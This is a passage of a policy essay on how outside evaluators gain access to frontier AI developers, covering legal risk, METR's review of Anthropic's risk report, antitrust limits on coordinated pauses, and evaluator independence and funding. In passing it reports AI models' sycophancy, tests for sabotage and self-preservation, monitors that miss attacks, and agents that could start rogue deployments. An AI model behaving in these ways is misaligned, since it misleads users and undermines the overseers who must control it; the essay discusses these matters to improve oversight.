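People other than the intended readers may get hold of an evaluator's report. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A company's exchanges with its own lawyers are generally exempt, but the company can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders.

Suppose an evaluator reports in March that a monitor fails to catch a certain kind of attack, and in June such an attack harms someone. The injured party can use the report to show that the developer knew about the weakness. Without it, they would have to argue that a careful developer would have looked for the weakness and found it. Courts do hold companies responsible for what they should have known, so ignorance is a poor defence where everyone agrees on what a careful company checks. There is no such agreement yet for the dangers that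 worry evaluators most, so ignorance is likely to carry the least legal risk in the areas where investigation is most needed.

It is hard to say how much this legal risk affects developers' decisions. None has publicly given it as a reason for refusing access, but a company's lawyers would probably advise against doing so. An assessment that led to prompt repairs would also help the developer in court. The risk is greatest for a company that commissions an assessment and then ignores the results, and it may do some good if it makes ignoring them expensive.

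Redaction offers only partial protection, because the redacted material remains in the company's files. After METR published its assessment of research acceleration, Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that legislators should want to see the full report. Much of the underlying data would exist without METR, but METR added an expert's account of what the data meant, which a busy congressional committee would find useful. Any developer considering a similar assessment can see that a fuller version may come out after the public one.

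### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

The research-acceleration section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides the best evidence of what a developer leaves out when it writes about its own safety. Anthropic published the report, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August and gave METR a fuller private version.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets a threshold in its own safety policy only if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic had revised this threshold since its previous report. In May, METR had complained that the February version overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research itself.

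Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors and also reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products. Anthropic was less definite in private. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

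METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the threshold of two, a gap far too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

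Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side the true figure fell on. The unravelling argument rules out lies but allows vague truths, and it assumes that readers are extremely suspicious of them. Such a reader, told only that a figure is below 2, would conclude that it is almost 2, since a company with a figure of 1.3 would have said so. In this case, that conclusion would have been right. Ordinary readers are more trusting, and someone who saw only the August headline could easily have imagined a speed-up of a third or a half.

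Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It had to summarise, and since it considered the estimate too high, if anything, it could fairly write "not yet". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic also gave METR the private version voluntarily. It had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but it evidently let METR publish the comparison that made its wording look bad. If it had mainly wanted to hide the discrepancy, it could have redacted the comparison or refused the review.

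Still, readers got the comparison on 5 November, twelve weeks after the original claim. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought, based on METR's public report, that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the disagreement had been partly about how to read a forecast.

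A second review of the same risk report suggests what Anthropic most wants to protect. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. The news was not good for Anthropic, which had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Yet it removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment, where the details could have helped a rival. This fits a worry about competitors better than a worry about embarrassment. The evidence is thin, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report and had far less secret material to give away.

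## How does competition between developers affect the decision to open up?

How much a developer loses by opening up depends partly on what its rivals do. If Anthropic and OpenAI each hold back a model for two weeks while outsiders examine it, neither gains on the other, but if only one waits, the other can sign up its customers. A month of an engineer's time spent answering evaluators' questions is a bigger loss when a rival's engineers spend that month improving a model. The rival can also read whatever the evaluators publish and look for the same faults in its own models without giving outsiders access to them.

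These disadvantages mostly cancel out if every developer opens up, but the risk that evaluators will carry knowledge from one company to another remains and may grow.

### What a shared evaluator carries

Few organisations are qualified to evaluate AI models in depth, so the same ones end up working inside competing companies. METR has a team at Anthropic and an agreement to study a large training run at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues warned that such evaluators could unintentionally pass on know-how. This could happen without anyone leaking a document. For example, an evaluator might learn at one company that a certain way of rewarding a model made it much better at long tasks, then ask at another company whether anyone has looked at the side effects of rewarding models that way. An engineer there may guess that somebody else found the idea worth trying.

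The leading developer has the most to lose if evaluators who work with several developers pass on training methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has eight useful methods its rival lacks, and the rival has two the leader lacks. If each method has a one in ten chance of reaching the other developer through a shared evaluator, the leader can expect to give away 0.8 of a method and receive 0.2. The rival should be happy with that exchange. Unfortunately, the leader's models are often the ones outsiders most need to examine.

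Some of what evaluators learn at one developer is worth sharing with others. If they find a hole in one company's monitoring, they ought to check for it at the next. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists sharing incidents and near-misses among the main ways developers could work together, because it stops them from repeating each other's mistakes. Strict separation between an evaluator's teams would block this sharing along with the harmful kind. No developer appears to have publicly reported losing a training method through a shared evaluator, but such a loss would be hard to notice and harder to prove.

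### Two invented games

In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to open up. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B opens | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A stays closed | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both do better if both open than if neither does, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more. But a developer that opens alone bears the delay and expense, while its rival launches first and learns from the published findings. If A thinks B will open with probability $p$, its expected payoffs are

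$$\text{open: } 4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

$$\text{closed: } 5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$$

Staying closed is better for A by 1, whatever A believes about B. The same is true for B, so both stay closed and get 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses for the companies' choice about whether to slow down.

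Now change the 5 to a 3. This could happen if customers and officials became suspicious of a developer that stayed closed after its rival had opened. A's payoff from staying closed becomes $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, so opening is better when

$$1 + 3p > 2 + p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each developer will now open up if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Mistrust could still keep both closed, with a payoff of 2 each, but a conditional promise is enough to prevent this. If A promises to open up once B has, B can believe it, because A will then earn 4 by keeping its promise and only 3 by breaking it.

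In the first game, B has no reason to believe the same promise, because it can work out in advance that A would earn 5 by breaking it once B has opened. Someone has to enforce the promise, and any penalty larger than 1 for staying closed would be enough. The developers could also enforce it themselves if they face the choice repeatedly. If each closes for good once the other cheats, a developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Neither gains by cheating as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Most companies would easily meet that condition, but one that expects the next few months to decide who leads the industry might not.

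Trust is harder with more developers, even in the second game. Suppose a developer benefits from opening only if all five of its rivals also open, and it thinks each has an 85 percent chance of doing so. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five open is about 44 percent, so the developer stays closed even though it expects each of them to open.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged unconditionally to host embedded evaluators. This fits neither game, because in both a developer that may end up opening alone should hesitate. Presumably Anthropic thought this kind of access was worth having even if no other developer followed, or was fairly sure that one would. The games probably better describe access that exposes training methods, and Anthropic later removed much of the evidence about those methods from METR's report to avoid helping rivals.

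### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The two companies had already tried a direct exchange in June and July 2025, when each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that each gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters, through developer interfaces, and that they published their findings at the same time. The tests used simulated situations to look for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and cooperation with misuse.

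Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but both found faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and they sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models trained to reason before answering, including o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its refusals.

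*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, records that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions tested. This result deserves more trust than the rest because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish a finding that favored a competitor.

In the exchange, each company gave the other black-box access, with looser filters, to models that any customer could already use. Neither is known to have shown the other its unreleased models, weights, activations or training records. Felstead regards the restriction to public models as a shortfall, but it also kept the risk low. Both companies did similar work and risked similar embarrassment, and neither had to reveal how it had built its models.

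Techzine reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. The companies do not appear to have announced a second round, and OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are all with organisations that do not sell frontier models. Rival developers make unusually good testers because they know from experience what goes wrong in training. But they are also the outsiders a developer least wants to read its training records, so cross-testing will probably stay shallow.

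### Access as a check on promises to slow down

Competition can also give developers a reason to want access, because a developer willing to slow down if its rivals did needs to know whether they have. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

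By June, Anthropic had stated that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is a conditional promise like the one in the second game. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to check that others had met the condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Under his plan, every frontier company first takes in embedded evaluators, which he called "the key step for *verifiability*". Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

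The first game gives a rough idea of what verification is worth. Read "open" as "slow down", and suppose that a developer which secretly speeds up earns 5 a round until the others notice, after which everybody races and earns 2. If noticing takes $L$ rounds, and $\delta$ is how much a developer values each round relative to the one before, keeping the promise pays when

$$\delta^{L} \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

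$\delta$ need only be a third if speeding up is detected after one round, but it has to be about 0.76 if detection takes four rounds, and fewer developers will be that patient. Embedded evaluators can't stop a company from speeding up, but they can shorten the time in which it profits from doing so secretly.

The access evaluators need depends on what the developer has promised. Dates are the easiest to check. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. To confirm the delay, an evaluator would need a complete list of large training runs and records of how the company's chips were used. To confirm the 14-day wait, they would need logs of who used the model and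 for what. Deciding whether an experiment counted as capability research or safety research would take judgement, and probably interviews.

Limits on the rate of progress would be much harder to verify, as METR's acceleration assessment shows. Even with Anthropic's internal figures, METR's main estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.7, this evidence would have suggested a breach, but not strongly enough to justify a rival in abandoning the agreement. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because most of the year that METR measured came before he made those calls.

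An evaluator also has to be confident that the developer isn't hiding other work. A developer could rent chips from a cloud company or train through a partner. Contracts, spending and electricity use should make a very large training run difficult to hide, but improvements that come from better methods leave much less evidence. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, one of the things a rival would most want verified, but Anthropic withdrew the check.

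Rivals would need to hear little of what an evaluator learns about a company. The evaluator could report in one sentence that the company had kept its promise, without revealing any training methods. This would convince rivals only if they trusted the evaluator and the company could not redact an unfavourable verdict. The evaluator would still know every company's secrets, so there would still be a risk that it carried them from one company to another.

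Critics of Amodei's plan object more to who would set the pace than to the checking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A slowdown agreed now could help preserve Anthropic's lead even if Amodei's fears are sincere. Embedded evaluators would not remove that suspicion, because they can confirm that companies are following a limit but cannot say whether it is fair.

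The plan also depends on companies that have made no commitments. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's idea of a verified pause as an extremely complex process of arms control. Developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and evaluators inside American companies cannot report on a training run in China.

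### What competition law allows

American antitrust law places few limits on a company's own decision to let in an evaluator. The legal risk arises when competitors make agreements with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A joint promise to train or release models more slowly closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

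The antitrust risk of pausing development depends on how the pause is arranged. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) described four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court might well find the contract illegal *per se*. If a law requires them to pause, doing so does not violate antitrust law.

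In the remaining design, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct contract, especially if the tests are objective and the auditor is independent. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products, so a court could see the arrangement as a restriction of output made through an intermediary.

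Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating are all evidence that the companies had an agreement and of what its terms were. An embedded evaluator's records could therefore show that a developer kept its promise and also help prove that the promise was illegal.

A court might not accept the defense that the agreement made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's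 lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down and so making the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Whether or not the case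 succeeds, it gives executives a reason to be careful about publicly offering to do something if their competitors do the same.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao called the companies' request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

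Much useful cooperation probably needs no antitrust exemption. Felstead expects that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would usually be legal under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by that rule, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it would much more clearly cover a jointly designed test than a joint pause. Developers would still have to be careful when testing unreleased models, which could reveal a competitor's plans or launch dates.

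The Frontier Model Forum already runs an arrangement of this milder kind, an agreement announced in March 2025 under which its members share safety information. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange embarrassing incidents or mostly general advice. The agreement may help developers learn from each other's mistakes, but it gives independent evaluators no right to see anything.

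Clearer antitrust rules would help a little. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, and they took comments until 21 May (DOJ, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for safety cooperation, but several wanted guidance, including prompt answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Agency guidance would not stop private parties from suing, however, as they did in September.

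## Can an evaluator report freely when it needs the company's permission to look?

Deep access has mostly been voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. An organisation like METR would then lose the models, records and interviews that its risk assessments depend on. The developer would lose some credibility and free fault-finding, but it could look for another evaluator. Both sides know this, which can affect what the evaluator writes even if nobody makes a threat.

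Suppose future access is worth $F$ to an evaluator, and publishing an unflattering claim raises the chance of losing that access by $q$. If publishing the claim is worth $v$, the evaluator gains by publishing only when

$$v > qF$$

With $F$ at 100 and $q$ at 5 percent, the evaluator leaves any claim worth less than 5 out of the report. Evidence that a model was about to escape would be worth far more than that. A remark that engineers seemed slow to answer alarms might be worth less, although it could turn out to be the early warning. This can happen even if the evaluator isn't selfish. $F$ may consist entirely of future dangers that it hopes to find and report, so leaving out a minor criticism can look like the responsible choice every time.

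Deeper access makes $F$ larger, so an embedded evaluator has more to report but also more to lose by reporting it. A public promise of access helps by lowering $q$, because if Anthropic removed METR's team a few weeks after a critical report, people would notice and infer that the report was the reason.

Small omissions can add up to a skewed report. An evaluator might have ten favourable claims and ten unfavourable ones, with its confidence spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent in each group. If it publishes favourable claims when it is at least 60 percent sure, but criticisms only when it is at least 90 percent sure, readers will see about eight favourable claims and two criticisms, even though the evidence was evenly balanced and the evaluator believed everything it published.

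The published evidence can become skewed even if no evaluator withholds anything. Two honest organisations may interpret ambiguous results differently. If the developer renews its agreement only with the more charitable one, later reports will be more charitable too.

### METR's account of its own pilot

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In its account of the early-2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design, leading to the option to withdraw silently. It also affected smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies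 on capabilities or safety.

The omitted claims are probably the least worrying part, because a careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim about anyone. But readers can't tell from METR's account whether it also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies. Avoiding comparisons seems more harmful. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much better than the others, customers and officials could not easily learn which one, and that company got little credit for its work.

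METR still stands by its conclusions. It had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier projects, and except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

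METR's main finding, that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, supports this defence, because an evaluator anxious to please the companies would not have chosen to publish it. But the finding applied to the companies as a group, so it did not embarrass any one of them. Publishing a finding that singled out one company would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

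METR has published findings of that kind about Anthropic. In May 2026, shortly before the pilot report came out, it criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research, and by October Anthropic had given it deeper access. Anthropic held a veto over the October review of its misalignment risks. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to that review after hearing the company's comments but did not change any conclusion. In November METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about whether its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR's criticism has evidently not led Anthropic to end its access so far. Outsiders can't tell how typical this is, because an evaluator that lost access after a harsh confidential report might be unable to say so.

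A reader commented under METR's account, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was a fair description of the pilot. It may be less true of Anthropic now that the company has publicly committed to hosting evaluators, though Anthropic could still replace METR with another evaluator.

### Gyges's case against METR

Four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and gave METR as an example, Gyges wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges objected to METR's social ties to AI company staff, Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access, and METR's size. METR had told journalists that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thought METR was too small even to record what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it.

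A small team can still learn a good deal by sampling. If a monitor fails in 3 percent of a company's transcripts, an evaluator who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure:

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The number of people a company employs doesn't affect an evaluator's chance of finding a failure in a random sample of transcripts. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who reads 100 has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The method also works only if the evaluator draws the sample or can confirm that the company drew it fairly. Gyges is right that METR can't supervise all of Anthropic, but METR can check particular claims if Anthropic lets it choose what to look at.

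Gyges also objects that METR accepts free model use worth millions of dollars from AI companies. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about \$71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably pay for at least some of this use, which would be an easy way to weaken the objection.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR \$10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR bans donations from employees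 of frontier companies, but the ban does not cover investors.

This chain of funding seems too indirect to explain any particular finding, but it could still reduce public trust. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, staff are supposed to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment after reading them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and similar organisations. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors, and if staff moved freely among all three.

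METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. This partly answers the criticism about friendships, but METR itself decides what a reasonable person would think of its conflicts. Gyges suggested that it hire an accounting firm to review them publicly. An organisation with \$71 million in new commitments could afford this, and the review would be useful whatever it found.

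Anthropic's criteria don't settle whether an evaluator can report freely, either. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria don't exclude a friend of the people being assessed. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so it mostly avoids financial dependence. But anyone who assesses Anthropic from the inside depends on it operationally, because the work stops if the company withdraws its models and records.

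Under METR's approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October 2026, METR can tell readers about important redactions. Anthropic also cannot veto the embedded team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These terms help METR publish an honest report, but they don't ensure that it will have the access to write another. Gyges's point about revocable access therefore stands, and only an outside power, such as a law that appoints examiners, could fully remove the problem.

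Redaction also makes the evaluator's personal ties matter more. Readers who can see all the evidence in a report can check the reasoning and largely ignore those ties. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of research acceleration, so readers had to rely much more on METR's judgement.

Gyges goes too far in calling METR complicit in a lie for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR and Gyges seem to agree that these arrangements fall well short of regulation. But METR wrote that post before it had a team inside Anthropic, and it would help if METR now said what the team's presence does not guarantee.

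### Who could pay

An evaluator may also depend on the developer for income. How evaluators are funded affects both how freely they can report and how many qualified ones there are.

Developers can pay for large-scale evaluation without waiting for anyone else. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least \$1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, which covers model testing, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic's share would average at least \$200 million a year, far more than donors have given METR.

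The drawback is that the evaluator then needs the same company for both access and income. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees would almost certainly fall below the 10 to 15 percent of income that Brundage and colleagues mention as a warning sign in other industries. A small specialist firm would not have that protection. Accenture may still want more from Anthropic than evaluation fees, because its main business is helping companies and governments use technology, including AI. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

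An evaluator funded by donors doesn't risk losing income from the developer because of its findings. Donors can also fund work that no company would commission. Relying on donations doesn't necessarily mean low pay, since METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs." But an evaluator that relies on a few large donors may lose funding if their priorities change, and some of those donors own shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

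Tech Policy Press proposes instead that frontier companies pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If six companies contributed equally and one left over a report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by that company could lose all of its income. A steady fund could also let new evaluators hire staff before winning a client. But the companies would still be paying, and an evaluator whose methods were awkward for all of them might struggle to get money. Each company would also have a reason to let the others pay instead of contributing itself. The fund's independence would depend largely on who ran it.

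The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. Neutral assignment is probably the most valuable part, because it would stop developers from choosing the evaluator they expect to be most lenient. Accreditation and steady fees could also attract new firms, though strict requirements might keep small ones out. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the auditors could presumably stay out.

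Public funding also puts pressure on evaluators. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of American federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. A government may not welcome a report that slows down its own AI companies if it wants them to lead the world or depends on one of them for military software. METR avoids relying on any single government by having support from the UK's AI Security Institute as well as its contract with the European AI Office.

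Insurers would have a better reason than most payers to want bad news, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of an accident that costs the world \$1 trillion, and the insurer has \$10 billion. The expected harm is \$1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is at most

$$0.001 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ million}$$

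It would therefore have a financial reason to care about at most 1 percent of the expected harm. Insurers would pay for evaluations of ordinary failures, such as leaked data or bad advice, much more readily than for work on loss of control. They might also keep the results to themselves. Because some insurers now exclude AI-related harm from coverage, the insurance industry won't support many evaluators soon.

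If new organizations paid for evaluations, that would not immediately bring new people into the field. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board, was previously METR's chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, so ties like these will be hard to avoid for some time.

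### AEF-1 and the conditions for embedding

Evaluators have tried to agree on rules for their own independence. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum published its AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

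Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator, or staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The Forum cites three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health; METR, for the report on its four-company pilot; and SecureBio. All three are evaluators, and METR helped develop the standard.

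In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist misses obvious conflicts. It covers only current jobs, while the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the acceleration assessment, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which went beyond what the checklist required, and an evaluator that did only the minimum might not have disclosed it.

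He also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a rival developer from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI might reasonably want to know how Goodfire keeps information about OpenAI from reaching an investor.

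In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published five further conditions, this time for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Condition | What it requires | How current arrangements compare |
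|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or governance by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no payment from AI companies. Accenture would fall short if it did significant other business with Anthropic. |
| Different viewpoints | Several evaluators, with freedom to explain how their conclusions differ | OpenAI has agreements with four. Anthropic works with three, but gives METR the most access. |
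| Transparency | Openness about methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and redactions only on limited grounds | Transluce's full findings will go to an OpenAI oversight committee. The permitted grounds include critical intellectual property, so Anthropic's large cuts to METR's assessment might qualify. |
| No retaliation | Protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic can still end its access. |
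| Employee-level access | The access that senior staff have for comparable work, and candid private talks with employees | METR comes close at Anthropic. Transluce considers its own access at OpenAI less than an employee's. |

The conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it does little about the evaluator's incentive to please a developer that might hire it again.

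Access raises the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the way hopes of future access shape a current evaluation, and a disclosure form is certainly a poor remedy, because almost every evaluator hopes to return and would disclose the same thing. The Forum's later condition against retaliation comes closer to addressing the problem, but the protections it spells out concern lawsuits and funding. If a developer let an agreement lapse after a critical report, it could cite cost, security or a change of priorities, and the evaluator would have great difficulty proving that the report was the real reason.

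## Can technical and contractual safeguards make deep access less risky?

Deep access is risky partly because people could take confidential information, and developers and evaluators can reduce that risk without trusting each other more. The developer needs to protect its model's weights, training methods and security details, and the evaluator needs to protect its tests. If the evaluator's prompts end up in the developer's training data, the next model can learn the right answers to those prompts without becoming any safer.

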